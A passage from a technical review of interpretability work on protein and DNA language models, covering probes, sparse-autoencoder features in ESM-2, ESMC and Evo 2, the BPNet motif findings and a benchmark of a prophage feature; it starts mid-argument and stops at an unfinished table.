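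Nainani and colleagues change the network's internals and measure the effect on a contact predictor, a probe that researchers added to ESM-2 after training. Their experiments therefore show which features the contact prediction depends on, but not whether ESM-2 needs contacts for its original task of filling in amino acids.

A probe also doesn't show that the network represents the concept as a single unit. Thorstenson found that in the smallest ESM-2, one attention head was the best contact predictor for more than 65% of proteins. In the 650-million-parameter version, no head was best for even half of the proteins, and the best head varied between proteins. The regression adds these heads together because a person has labelled all their outputs "contact", but the network may never combine them.

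Researchers could test whether ESM-2 uses contacts by disabling the attention heads that encode them and measuring how well the model predicts hidden amino acids. If it uses contacts, its predictions should get worse mainly at residues whose contact partners are visible, and the decline should be larger than when researchers disable the same number of other heads.

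## Features found without labels in protein models

Researchers using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reverse the order of a probe study. They first extract thousands of features from a protein model, then compare them with a database of known biology. If the model organized proteins in ways unfamiliar to biologists, few features should match.

InterPLM, by Simon and Zou, is the most detailed comparison of this kind. It appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in *Nature Methods* in 2025. The preprint covers the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million weights.

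### Matching features to Swiss-Prot

Simon and Zou trained their SAEs on the model's representations of 5 million protein sequences, without annotations. They then turned Swiss-Prot's annotations of 50,000 proteins into labels for individual residues. For example, if Swiss-Prot lists a zinc finger at positions 40 to 62, each of those residues gets the label "zinc finger". The 433 labels that were common enough to test included active sites, disulfide bonds (links between two cysteines), chemically modified residues and many named domains.

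A feature has a strength at every residue, but a label is either present or absent. To compare the two, Simon and Zou rescaled each feature to a maximum strength of 1 and treated it as active wherever its strength exceeded a threshold. They tried five thresholds between 0 and 0.8 and used the one with the best F1 score. They counted a feature as matching a concept if its F1 was above 0.5.

Testing 10,240 features against 433 concepts at five thresholds requires about 22 million comparisons per layer. To exclude chance results, Simon and Zou searched for matches in half of the proteins and counted only those that also scored above 0.5 in the other half.

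Simon and Zou trained their SAEs without labels but used human labels to choose which ones to publish. For each layer, they trained 20 SAEs with different settings and kept the one whose features best matched Swiss-Prot annotations. The other SAEs might give a lower estimate of how common familiar biological features are.

In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, and together they covered up to 143 of the 433 concepts. The journal version seems to give a slightly lower feature count. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, cites it as reporting 2,309 features and the same 143 concepts. The comparisons below use the preprint's figures, since the difference is too small to affect them.

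### Two residues or a whole domain

The F1 scores depend heavily on Simon and Zou's decision to count recall per domain. One feature is active at two positions in the domain that defines tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It is active at those positions in all 45 tyrosine recombinases in the test set and never outside such a domain, so its precision is 1. But the domain is hundreds of residues long, and the feature covers only 1.1% of the labelled residues. With standard recall,

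F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.011 ÷ (1 + 0.011) ≈ 0.02

and the feature fails badly. Per domain, though, recall is 45/45 = 1, and F1 is also 1. Simon and Zou still count precision residue by residue.

Counting recall per domain is reasonable, because a feature that appears in every tyrosine recombinase and nowhere else clearly has something to do with tyrosine recombinases. But a high domain-adjusted F1 shows only that a feature is active mostly inside domains of one kind and at least once in most of them, whereas a high standard F1 would show that it marks out the whole domain. The feature could be responding to a few amino acids that only these proteins share. The 143 matched concepts therefore show that ESM-2 has internal markers for up to 143 kinds of site or region, but not that it represents where each region begins and ends.

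The domain-adjusted score is also fairly lenient on precision. A feature that activates in every labelled domain has a recall of 1, so its F1 exceeds 0.5 whenever its precision exceeds one third. Nearly two thirds of its activity can therefore fall outside the label.

A match can give a feature the wrong name even when the concept behind it is familiar. Three features matched "TonB-dependent receptor beta-barrel", the barrel of beta strands in receptors that import nutrients through the outer membrane of bacteria. One feature is specific to these receptors and scores 0.998. The other two score 0.793 and 0.611 because they are active in many kinds of beta barrel. If the lowest-scoring feature is active in every labelled receptor, its precision is only about 0.44. "Beta barrel" would be a better name for this feature.

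Many features also share a label. The 2,548 features match 143 concepts, an average of about 18 features per concept. Kinases, for example, are enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. In one group of kinase features, one is active on a helix and a strand just before the loop where the reaction takes place, and others are active at different spots near that loop. The SAE thus has separate features for parts of the kinase domain, which Swiss-Prot covers with one label.

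With standard recall, the number of matches would fall, mostly among long domains. Scores for single-residue labels would stay the same, because the residue is the whole region.

### Comparison with neurons and scrambled weights

Simon and Zou ran the same analysis on neurons, their term for the 320 numbers that make up each representation. At most 46 neurons in a layer matched a concept, and they covered 15 concepts. Simon and Zou take the gap between 46 neurons and 2,548 features as strong evidence of superposition.

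Much of that gap reflects the number of units tested, since 14% of neurons matched, compared with 25% of SAE features. The difference between 15 and 143 concepts is better evidence, because 320 neurons could have covered all 143. The method still favoured the SAE. Simon and Zou chose the best of 20 SAEs, while the neurons were fixed. They also counted a neuron as active only when its value was high, so they would have missed a neuron that signals a concept with a strongly negative value.

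*Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* later compared SAE features with single numbers of the representation in the same 8-million-weight model and found much smaller differences. The single numbers scored higher for the residue that accepts a proton in an enzyme's active site (0.82 against 0.72), while SAE features scored higher for the sequences that direct a protein into a chloroplast (0.95 against 0.89). Familiar concepts are clearly present in the model, but these results weaken the claim that researchers need an SAE to see them.

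The control model, whose weights were scrambled at random, gave a much clearer result. None of its features matched any Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds matched individual amino acids. Simon and Zou tried six settings per layer for this model, compared with 20 for the trained one, but that could hardly explain a difference between zero and thousands of matching features.

As with secondary structure, a network with random weights would struggle to match these concepts, because the same amino acid can occur inside or outside a kinase domain. The matches in InterPLM therefore come from training. They do not show whether the model has learned what kinases do or only which sequences they share, and Swiss-Prot's annotations are based partly on sequence comparisons.

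### Larger models match more protein families

Parsan, Yang and Yang compared the smallest ESM-2 to the version with 3 billion weights in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They used the same domain-adjusted score and a slightly longer list of 476 concepts.

They tried two SAE designs. A TopK SAE sets a hard limit on the number of active features, here about 100 per residue. A Matryoshka SAE also divides its dictionary into nested groups, each of which contains the smaller ones and has to reconstruct the representation by itself. This encourages the SAE to put broad features in the smallest group and add finer ones in the larger groups.

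The table combines their results with those of Simon and Zou, which are the two rows with 433 concepts.

| ESM-2 version | Units tested | Concepts matched |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million weights | 320 neurons | 15 of 433 (3%) |
| 8 million weights | 10,240 SAE features | 143 of 433 (33%) |
| 8 million weights | 20,480 Matryoshka SAE features | 72 of 476 (15%) |
| 8 million weights | 20,480 TopK SAE features | 95 of 476 (20%) |
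| 3 billion weights | 20,480 Matryoshka SAE features | 233 of 476 (49%) |
| 3 billion weights | 20,480 TopK SAE features | 233 of 476 (49%) |

The larger model matches far more concepts with either design. In a revised version of their preprint, Simon and Zou also report that the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 captures substantially more concepts than the smallest ESM-2 model. These results are evidence against the idea that better models move away from human concepts.

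The results for the smallest model also show that the number of matched concepts depends on the SAE as well as the network. Three SAEs yielded 72, 95 and 143 concepts from the same network. The label lists differ slightly, but the two designs that Parsan and colleagues tested used the same list, and one produced 844 matching feature-concept pairs while the other produced 287.

Named domains account for 89% of the additional concepts found in the larger model, with either SAE design. The larger model matched about 76% of the 256 domains on the list, compared with 20–28% for the smaller model, but only five or six of the 37 motifs, compared with two or three. The scoring favours domains, since one active residue is enough for a whole domain to count as found. But the result also fits the evidence from contact prediction that larger models store the patterns of more protein families.

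Other studies found many features tied to families. Gujral and colleagues at MIT (*PNAS*, 2025) expanded a representation of 480 numbers into about 20,000 features and used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to interpret them. MIT News reported that the features most often corresponded to protein families and to certain functions, such as metabolic and biosynthetic processes. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* that ESM-2 represents a protein with a mix of features specific to one family and generic features that occur across many kinds of protein.

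Features for protein families are unsurprising in a network trained on sequences, because members of a family have similar sequences. A feature that activates on proteins that share a function but differ in sequence and shape would be stronger evidence that the network has learned biochemistry.

### The feature dictionary of ESMC

*Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, a Biohub preprint (Candido, Hayes and colleagues, 2026), reports a candidate for such a feature in the 6-billion-parameter version of ESMC. The main SAE takes its input from layer 60 of 80 and has 16,384 features, of which 64 can be active at each residue.

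Feature 6716 is active at the nucleophilic elbow, a sharp turn in the chain that holds an enzyme's reactive atom in position. This structure evolved independently in many protein families. According to Biohub, the feature was active at the elbow in 75 of 99 relevant enzymes, which have 25 different overall folds. A feature that responded only to one family's sequence could not do this. Precision matters as much as this 76% recall, because if the feature were also active at many other sharp turns, it would need a different label. Researchers can check its precision because the activations for all 6.8 billion proteins in Biohub's atlas are public, according to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026).

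The features also carry information about what individual mutations do. Biohub used 108 of them in a linear model to predict how mutations change the activity of Src, a kinase. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the measured effects. Fitting the model required measurements, so the result shows that the features contain this information, as a successful probe would.

Biohub's *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas* describes 16,384 features that organize protein biology at every level, from single residues to three-dimensional folds. Researchers choose the number of features, so it isn't a count of the concepts in the model. The dictionaries available in Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders* range from 8,192 to 131,072 features. A small dictionary may have one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one may have separate features for zinc fingers, iron-sulfur clusters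 and calcium-binding loops. The choice of dictionary size therefore partly determines how finely the SAE divides biology, and a feature can fail to match a label just because the dictionary is too large or too small for that label.

Every feature in the main dictionary also has a description, written by an AI agent that examined about 195,000 annotated proteins from Swiss-Prot. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* describes the agent as mapping features onto known biology from protein databases. An agent with this task will produce a familiar-sounding description whether or not the feature matches known biology, so complete coverage is not evidence that all 16,384 features match it. To show that, the descriptions would need to predict where the features are active in new proteins.

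Latent Space's *ESM*, the notes to a podcast interview with Biohub's head of science, reports about 686 features, or about 4% of the dictionary, for disordered regions, which are stretches of a protein that have no fixed shape. They include separate features for kinds of disorder that biologists already distinguish, such as regions that mix positive and negative charges.

### Changing a feature's strength

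To test whether the model uses its features, Simon and Zou intervened on three that are active on the regularly spaced glycines of collagen, a protein in which every third residue is glycine. They hid the residue three places after a glycine in a seven-residue sequence, then raised the features' strength only at the visible glycine. The model's predicted probability of glycine rose at the hidden position as well.

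When they repeated the experiment with three features that mark glycine wherever it occurs, the probability rose only at the position they had changed. The collagen features therefore represent the spacing of the pattern as well as the amino acid. In a longer sequence with several hidden positions, the effect weakened with each repeat of the pattern and had mostly disappeared by about the fifth.

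This is better evidence of use than most of the work on contacts, because the output is the model's own prediction of a hidden amino acid. However, Simon and Zou tested only a few short sequences, and they picked glycine repeats, a very simple pattern, because the expected result is easy to state. It is harder to say which amino acids should change when a kinase feature becomes stronger.

Parsan and colleagues tried a feature with a less obvious effect on the sequence, one that correlates strongly with hydrophobicity, the tendency to avoid water. They lowered it in the representation of myoglobin, then passed the altered representation to ESMFold along with the correct sequence. In the predicted structure, the surface exposed to water grew by 31.5%, while the backbone moved by an average of 2.76 ångströms, within ESMFold's normal range of error. The increase makes sense, since residues that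 tolerate water can sit on the outside. But the detailed result concerns one protein, and Parsan and colleagues acknowledge that a simple probe for hydrophobicity might have worked as well.

They also checked how much structural information their SAE preserves. On 17 test proteins, ESMFold's average error was 2.9 ångströms when it received only the last layer of ESM-2, 3.2 when it received the SAE's reconstruction of that layer, and 15.1 without any information from ESM-2. The features together keep nearly everything that ESMFold needs, but this does not guarantee that the individual features are the right ones, as Korznikov and colleagues showed with artificial data.

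### What the unmatched features might be

Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of InterPLM's features across the layers. The best layer's count of 2,548 would be 25% of its 10,240 features, but Simon and Zou describe counting pairs of feature and concept in their methods section, so a feature with two labels may count twice. At least three quarters of that layer's features therefore have no match. Unmatched features could represent alien concepts, but there are several more ordinary reasons for a feature to go unmatched.

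The list of labels leaves out many familiar concepts. Simon and Zou did not score features against Swiss-Prot's annotations for membrane-crossing regions, DNA-binding regions, or repeated sequences, so even a perfect detector of membrane-crossing helices would have no label to match. Features for a single amino acid, such as the glycine features, also count as unmatched, although amino acids are familiar concepts. Other lists would cover some of the gaps. For example, *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) uses geometric annotations to interpret features from the same small ESM-2.

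The Swiss-Prot labels are also incomplete. Simon and Zou tested alpha helices and beta strands, but neither appears in their list of matches. Swiss-Prot records helices and strands only where a laboratory has determined the protein's structure. A feature that found every helix in every protein would be active on many unlabelled helices, which would lower its measured precision.

A feature can also be narrower or broader than any label. Suppose one branch of the kinase family contains a quarter of all kinases, and a feature is active in every member of that branch and nowhere else. Its precision is 1 but its recall is 0.25, so its F1 is 2 × 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.4 and it fails. Now suppose another feature responds to a loop that occurs in four domains, and its activity is spread evenly among them. For each domain, its recall is 1 but its precision is 0.25, so its F1 is again 0.4. A biologist could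 understand both features immediately. Counting recall by domain solves the problem for a feature that covers only part of each domain, but not for one that covers only some of the domains.

Other unmatched features may be artefacts of the SAE. Parsan and colleagues warn that SAEs can learn different features even when trained on the same data. Simon and Zou had 20 SAEs for each layer, so comparing them could show which unmatched features recur.

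Some features may represent biology that nobody has described. Many motifs, for example, may still be unknown. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database contained only about 350 curated motifs as of 2025. Finding a motif by experiment is laborious because it requires locating regions that share a function and then aligning them. The same paper notes that researchers know the sequence patterns of many whole domains but poorly understand what individual residues within them contribute. An SAE that splits a domain into a dozen parts might be showing divisions that biologists have yet to study.

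Adams and colleagues treat such features as hypotheses. When a feature helps predict a property of a protein but has no known function, they suggest that it plays a part in an unknown mechanism. One example comes from nanobodies, small antibody fragments derived from camels and llamas. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* used a fine-tuned protein model to predict the temperature at which a nanobody unfolds. Some features linked to high stability were active on disulfide bonds and on four positions already known to matter. Others were active on residues that nobody had identified as stabilizing. Those residues are still only candidates, and an expert had to interpret each feature by hand. If experiments confirm them, they would be new examples of a familiar concept, a residue that makes a protein more stable.

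### Three missing annotations

Simon and Zou investigated a few cases in which a feature was active on proteins without the expected label. One feature marks a single residue in the Nudix box, a motif in enzymes that break down certain nucleotide compounds. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. For the remaining protein, they found a reference to a Nudix motif in InterPro, another protein database. A second feature marks peptidase S1, a domain that cuts other proteins. It was also active on a protein without the label, and InterPro listed the domain for that protein.

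One feature with no Swiss-Prot match was active in bacterial glycosyltransferases, enzymes that transfer sugars. In one of these proteins, the residues where the feature is active are right beside the binding sites that Swiss-Prot lists for the sugar compound and a magnesium ion. Simon and Zou suggest that the corresponding positions in unlabelled proteins are also binding sites, but say this needs further validation.

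These cases show that some apparent errors are gaps in the database. They are hand-picked, however, so they don't show how many unmatched features have this explanation. Finding these gaps also may not require a protein model. In an open review on PREreview, reviewers of Simon and Zou's preprint asked whether BLAST, the standard program for finding similar sequences, would have led to the same annotations.

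When Biohub searched for proteins with the same enzymatic function, comparing their ESMC features worked better than comparing their sequences or structures, especially when fewer than 40% of the residues were identical. Such distant relatives are hard to find from sequence similarity alone.

### Descriptions written by a language model

Three cases cannot represent thousands of features, so Simon and Zou also tested whether a language model could explain features in bulk. For each of 1,200 randomly sampled features, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a table showing how strongly different proteins activated the feature, at which residues, and what Swiss-Prot records about each protein. Claude wrote a description of the feature, then received a new set of proteins without their activations and used the description to predict the feature's maximum activation in each.

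The median correlation between predicted and actual strengths was 0.72, so the description of a typical feature accounted for about half of the variation (0.72² ≈ 0.52). The Nudix feature reached 0.98. One of the less successful examples was a feature for a hexapeptide beta helix, a coil of the protein chain with a pattern that repeats every six residues. Swiss-Prot has no label for this shape, which appears in proteins with many different functions.

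How well a feature matched Swiss-Prot had almost no relation to how accurate its description was (correlation 0.11). This is the study's best evidence that many unmatched features are familiar or at least learnable. If most of them were concepts people could neither recognize nor learn, their descriptions should have been much less accurate than those of matched features.

The test of the descriptions was limited because Claude predicted only a feature's highest strength in each protein, not the residues where the feature would be active. Claude was also given each test protein's family and function, so a description such as "active in glycosyltransferases" could score well without identifying what in those proteins activates the feature. Simon and Zou used the scrambled model to check the Swiss-Prot matches, but the descriptions need a separate check because Heap and colleagues found that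 features from random language models can be just as easy to describe.

Sal Candido of Biohub said in an interview for Benchling's *Behind the Model* that an AI agent can make good guesses about an uncharacterized protein's function from the descriptions of its active features. He added that the ESMC preprint does not explore this, and he gave no success rate.

The sample of 1,200 also excluded any feature that was strongly active in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 proteins, because Simon and Zou needed enough examples to write and test each description. An SAE is most likely to get these rare features wrong, and a biologist would have the fewest examples to learn them from. If ESM-2 has concepts that people would struggle to grasp, the test may have left many of them out.

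## Genome models: motifs, gene boundaries and a test on new genomes

Researchers first studied the internals of DNA models in networks that predict where *transcription factors* bind to a genome. A transcription factor is a protein that binds to short motifs in DNA and raises or lowers the activity of nearby genes. Biologists had already catalogued many of these motifs, so they could compare them with the patterns the networks had learned.

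### Binding motifs and a spacing rule in BPNet

Early networks of this kind predicted only whether a factor bound somewhere in a stretch of DNA, or its average signal over 100 to 200 bases. In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) trained a network called BPNet to predict binding base by base. They used data from experiments on the factors Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4 in mouse embryonic stem cells. On chromosomes left out of training, BPNet located binding peaks about as accurately as a repeat of the experiment did.

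To find out which letters a prediction depends on, the team used *attribution*, which divides the prediction among the bases of the input. Their tool, DeepLIFT, compares the prediction for a sequence x with the prediction for a neutral reference x₀. It then works backwards through the network and gives each base a score cᵢ, such that

Σᵢ cᵢ = f(x) − f(x₀)

Suppose the predicted binding is 12 for a sequence of 1,000 bases and 2 for the reference. The bases' scores must add up to the difference, 10. If seven neighbouring bases score 1.3 each, they account for 9.1, and the other 993 add up to 0.9. Those seven bases are probably a binding site.

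Another tool, TF-MoDISco, collects the high-scoring stretches from all the sequences, aligns them and groups the similar ones. It then averages the scores at each position in a group to produce a motif. A traditional motif instead records how often each letter occurs at each position. This can mislead in retrotransposons, pieces of DNA that copy themselves around the genome, because their copies are nearly identical over long stretches and every letter looks important. Of the 51 motifs the team found, 18 were unusually long when measured by letter frequency, and most of these lay in repeated DNA. The attribution scores identified the short parts that affect binding.

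The other 33 were all interpretable binding motifs, many of them close variants of one another. They included the known motifs for Sox2 and Klf4, and the joint motif where Oct4 and Sox2 bind side by side. Those matches are unsurprising, because BPNet was trained to predict where these proteins bind. But the list also included known motifs for Zic3 and Esrrb, which were not among the four factors in the training data. BPNet had apparently learned these motifs because they help predict where those four bind, and the team confirmed them with further binding experiments.

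BPNet also led biologists to a new rule. Nanog binds more strongly when another Nanog motif or a Sox2 motif is nearby, and the effect peaks about every 10.5 bases of distance between the motifs. The DNA double helix makes a full turn every 10 to 11 bases, so motifs at the preferred distances are on the same side of the molecule. This learnable concept became familiar almost at once, since any molecular biologist can follow the explanation.

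Evidence from outside BPNet also supports the spacing rule. Avsec and colleagues found the same periodic spacing in the measured binding signal. *MEPP*, which describes a method that correlates motif positions with binding, also found a period of about 10 bases in the Sox2 motifs around Nanog sites. To test BPNet further, Avsec and colleagues edited two letters of a Sox2 motif or a Nanog motif at one site in living cells. As BPNet had predicted, disabling the Sox2 motif reduced Nanog binding nearby, while disabling the Nanog motif left Sox2 binding unchanged. The edits did not change the distance between motifs, so they test the cooperation between the two factors more directly than they test the 10.5-base rule.

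BPNet learned more than a list of motif sites captures. When cells lose Oct4 or Sox2, some regions of their DNA become less accessible. A linear model that used BPNet's last convolutional layer predicted these changes better than one that used only the motif sites. The difference could come from familiar features such as motif spacing, but nobody has accounted for all of it.

The method has since become a routine source of motifs. *ChromBPNet* applied it to DNA accessibility and found 41 to 60 distinct motifs in each of five human cell lines, few enough for a biologist to review by hand. *JASPAR 2026*, the latest release of a widely used motif database, includes motifs for 240 human transcription factors that came from BPNet models. Researchers who check a new network's motifs against the database will therefore partly be comparing them with the output of other networks.

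### Evo 2's training data and its features

Evo 2 trained on DNA sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements of binding that BPNet learned from. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes versions with 7 billion and 40 billion weights. They posted the preprint in February 2025, and *Nature* published the work in 2026, according to *Evo 2*, an update from Arc Institute, the nonprofit that led the project.

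The training collection holds more than 8.8 trillion letters from bacteria, archaea, eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi) and viruses that infect bacteria. For safety, the team left out viruses that infect eukaryotes. Human concepts still influenced the selection. In the first phase of training, about 35% of the data came from windows around eukaryotic genes, and another 18% consisted of messenger RNAs and augmented versions of them. Messenger RNAs have lost their introns, so Evo 2's training data could include the same gene with and without them. The data do not mark where exons begin, but this pairing provides indirect evidence of those boundaries that whole genomes alone would not.

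The SAE takes its input from layer 26 of the 32 layers in the smaller version. Goodfire, the interpretability company that trained it, tried several layers and reports in *Interpreting Evo 2* that layer 26 had the most interesting biologically relevant features on a first inspection. Choosing a layer this way favours familiar concepts, much as Simon and Zou's choice of the best-matching SAE did. The Evo 2 SAE's limit of 64 active features is an average over many bases, so a complicated stretch of DNA can use more features than a simple one.

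Simon and Zou compared every InterPLM feature with every label. Brixi and colleagues instead took one concept at a time and looked for the features whose activity differed most between DNA with the concept and DNA without it, a method they call *contrastive feature search*. This can show that a familiar concept has a matching feature, but not what share of the SAE's 32,768 features match a familiar concept.

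### Exons, introns and a mammoth gene

To find features for the parts of human genes, the team took 50 segments of chromosome 1 that were rich in exons. They scored each feature by

Σᵢ fᵢ(4mᵢ − 3)

where fᵢ is the feature's activity at base i, and mᵢ is 1 if the base has the label and 0 otherwise. Activity on a labelled base counts once in the feature's favour, and activity elsewhere counts three times against it. The score is therefore positive only if more than three quarters of the feature's activity falls on the label. From the features that ranked highest in many segments, the team chose one per concept by eye. They selected a feature for coding regions, one for introns, one for the first bases of an exon and one for an exon's last base.

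They then adjusted the labels and measured precision, recall and F1 on 1,000 human genes. "Exon start" had meant the first 50 bases of an exon during the search, and they narrowed it to the first 25 for the test to match where the feature was active. A feature that covered exactly the first 25 bases of every exon and nothing else would have a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of about 0.67 against the 50-base label, and would score 1 on both against the 25-base label. The narrower label describes the feature fairly, but it means the F1 score partly measures how well people fitted the label to the feature.

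For a biologist, an exon starts at a single point, the junction with the intron before it. Evo 2 predicts each base from the ones before it, so its representation of a base can't draw on later bases. A signal that lasts for 25 bases after the junction could mean "an exon has just begun", which helps predict the next base. The feature for an exon's last base is more surprising, because it becomes active before the intron has appeared and so must reflect a prediction that the exon is about to end.

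The coding-region feature is also active on the protein-coding genes of the bacterium *E. coli*. This is good evidence that the feature is general, because human and bacterial genes differ greatly in layout, and a feature based only on memorized human genes would not be active on both.

Brixi and colleagues also applied the exon and intron features to the woolly mammoth, whose genome was not in the training data. In the published test, which covers one gene, *PDK3*, the features lined up with the expected exons and introns. The expected exon positions came from the African elephant, a close relative whose genome was in Evo 2's training data, though not in the SAE's. The result shows that the features work on DNA that differs slightly from DNA in Evo 2's training data. A gene from a branch of life missing from that data would be a harder test.

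### Transcription-factor motifs and broken genes

For transcription-factor motifs, the team ran Evo 2 on 1,000 human promoters, the regions just before genes where many factors bind. They collected the 31 bases around every position where a feature was active, discarded the most repetitive stretches, and counted the letters at each position. They then calculated the information content of each position:

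2 + Σₐ pₐ log₂ pₐ

where pₐ is the frequency of letter a. A position that is always A has 2 bits, and a position where all four letters are equally common has 0. The team ranked features mainly by how sharp their patterns were, inspected the best ones by hand and compared them with a database of human and mouse motifs. Some closely resembled known binding motifs.

Unlike BPNet, Evo 2 was not trained on binding data, so these matches depend only on patterns in the genome. They are also weaker evidence about binding, because they show only that a feature responds to sequences resembling a motif, and a transcription factor often leaves many copies of its motif unbound.

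The team searched more carefully for a feature that responds to harmful mutations. Cells read coding DNA in groups of three letters, called codons, each of which specifies an amino acid or a stop. Deleting one letter causes a *frameshift*, which shifts every codon after it and usually ruins the protein. The team introduced several kinds of mutation into human genes and recorded how each feature changed. They kept features that were among the 20 most responsive to both frameshifts and premature stops, then removed any that were also among the 20 most responsive to single-letter substitutions. Three features remained, and the team studied one, f/24278, on separate sequences.

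The label "frameshift" is probably too narrow for f/24278, since the feature also responds to premature stop codons. It may mark coding DNA that no longer makes sense as a gene. The test was lenient about position, because any activity within 100 bases after the mutation counted as a success.

Evo 2's predictions, which can be tested without an SAE, give independent evidence that it has learned about codons. It assigns low probability to mutations in a gene's start codon and in the first two letters of later codons, where changes usually matter most. It also distinguishes between genetic codes. In most organisms TAA, TAG and TGA all mean stop, but in some single-celled organisms called ciliates only TGA does. Evo 2 treated the right codons as stops for each code, although for ciliates it needed 4,000 to 8,000 letters of context. This shows that the model uses the distinction in its training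 task.

### Helices and strands in a DNA model

Protein secondary structure is a more remote concept for a DNA model, because DNA letters specify codons, codons specify amino acids, and only the folded chain of amino acids has helices and strands. Brixi and colleagues labelled the helices and strands in *E. coli* proteins using structures predicted by AlphaFold. For each feature, they calculated the correlation between its activity along a gene and the protein's helix or strand labels. They kept the feature with the highest average correlation for each label, which was f/28741 for helices and f/22326 for strands.

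Both features were more active on the structures they were named after, but the team checked this in the same genome they had used to choose the features. Some of the match may therefore be chance, which a separate test set like Simon and Zou's would have revealed. Helices also tend to contain certain amino acids, so a feature that responded only to the codons for those amino acids would still correlate somewhat with helices. A test on other genomes, with amino acid composition held constant, would show how strongly the features track structure itself.

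### The prophage feature and CRISPR spacers

Feature f/19746, which received the most thorough follow-up, is active on prophages. A *prophage* forms when a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, inserts its DNA into a bacterium's genome, where it can remain for many generations. Brixi and colleagues marked the prophages in 100 bacterial genomes using geNomad, a program that combines a neural network with searches for known viral genes. Of all the features, f/19746 showed the largest average difference between prophages and the surrounding DNA. In *E. coli*, it was active on prophages that people had annotated separately, including a degraded one called CPZ-55.

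It was also active in a CRISPR array, part of a bacterial immune system. When a phage attacks, the bacterium can store a short piece of the phage's DNA, called a spacer, between copies of a repeated sequence. The activity could mean either that Evo 2 had memorized phage sequences or that it treats any sequence that follows a CRISPR repeat as phage DNA.

The team distinguished these explanations by altering the array:

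| Change to the CRISPR array | Activity of f/19746 on the spacers |
|---|---|
| None | Present |
| Scrambled spacers, natural repeats | Unchanged |
| Natural spacers, every repeat replaced by the same scrambled sequence | Lost on the first two spacers |
| Natural spacers, every repeat replaced by a different scrambled sequence | Lost |

The feature depends on the repeats. Memorized phage sequences cannot explain these results, because the feature stayed active on random letters and was inactive on real phage DNA. In the row with one constant scrambled repeat, the activity returned after the first two spacers, which suggests that Evo 2 can identify an array from repetition alone after a few copies.

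Brixi and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 associates CRISPR spacers with phages. This is reasonable, but a scrambled spacer is not viral DNA, so a biologist looking for prophages would count the feature's activity there as an error. The feature was also active in some regions that geNomad did not mark as phage. Examples of these regions contained genes for integrases and invertases, enzymes that insert or flip pieces of DNA. Both phages and other mobile pieces of DNA carry such genes, so "prophage" may be an approximate name for something broader.

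### Testing the prophage feature on 80 genomes

In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) tested feature f/19746 on 80 bacterial genomes from 47 species. The genomes contain 386 verified prophages, whose positions came from published, expert-reviewed datasets. Lindsey and colleagues had no part in choosing the feature, so this is a much better test than a few well-chosen examples.

They scored it by the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC):

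MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of correct positive and negative calls, and FP and FN are the numbers of false ones. A perfect detector has an MCC of 1, and random guessing scores about 0. The MCC is useful here because prophages make up a small part of a genome. Suppose 50 of 1,000 segments are prophage, and a detector marks 33 of them along with 17 other segments. It classifies 96.6% of segments correctly, but a detector that marked nothing would still classify 95% correctly. The first detector's MCC is (33 × 933 − 17 × 17) ÷ (50 × 950), or about 0.64, which better reflects that about a third of the segments it marks are wrong and that it misses about a third of the prophage segments.

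The average MCC of f/19746 was 0.636, close to its score in this example. A classifier that Lindsey and colleagues trained on Evo 2's representations reached 0.680, and geNomad, the best conventional tool, reached 0.794. The feature's performance varied widely between genomes. In some, it was active on the prophages and inactive elsewhere, while in others it was noisy throughout or active at scattered places unrelated to prophages.

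It is impressive that a single feature from an SAE trained without labels came within 0.05 MCC of a classifier trained on thousands of labelled phage and bacterial fragments. But Lindsey and colleagues computed both scores after rescaling the signal for each genome, smoothing it, merging nearby regions and removing weak or short ones. These steps raised the classifier's MCC from 0.439 to 0.680. Without them, f/19746 would probably also match prophages less well, with an MCC below 0.636.

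Lindsey and colleagues offer two explanations for the uneven results. Evo 2 may have had too little training on some groups of bacteria, or it may spread information about prophages over several features, of which f/19746 is only one. The classifier's better score fits the second explanation, because the classifier can combine everything in the representation. Too little training would mean that the model has a human-like concept but applies it poorly to unfamiliar bacteria. If the information is spread out, the model may divide prophages into parts that biologists do not normally separate.

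Some of the apparent errors may also be mistakes in the human labels. The benchmark's models together marked 305 regions that the published annotations did not list as prophages. The researchers reviewed these regions by hand and judged 22 likely to be phage and 92 possibly phage. The other 191 had weak phage signals, were other kinds of mobile DNA or were unlikely to be phage. Mobile elements share genes and degrade over time, so even experts cannot always say what counts as a prophage.

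### Would an untrained DNA model do as well?

Brixi and colleagues do not describe a random-weights control for their features. This is a significant gap because several studies have found that untrained genome models perform surprisingly well. Vishniakov, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024) compared seven models with randomly initialized versions on 52 tasks in *Genomic Foundationless Models*. The random versions were strong baselines, and those that process DNA one letter at a time often matched or beat larger pretrained models that group letters together. *Improving Genomic Models via Task-Specific Self-Pretraining* (2025) mentions that random models have also done well on tasks involving enhancers, stretches of DNA that boost gene activity.

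Lindsey and colleagues tested this with a simpler task than finding prophages in a whole genome. They took DNA fragments, half from phages and half from bacteria, and trained a linear probe on a model's representations to tell the two apart. They repeated the test on models with random weights. The table gives the MCC for the longest fragments they used with each model.

| Model | Main training data | Trained | Random weights |
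|---|---|---|---|
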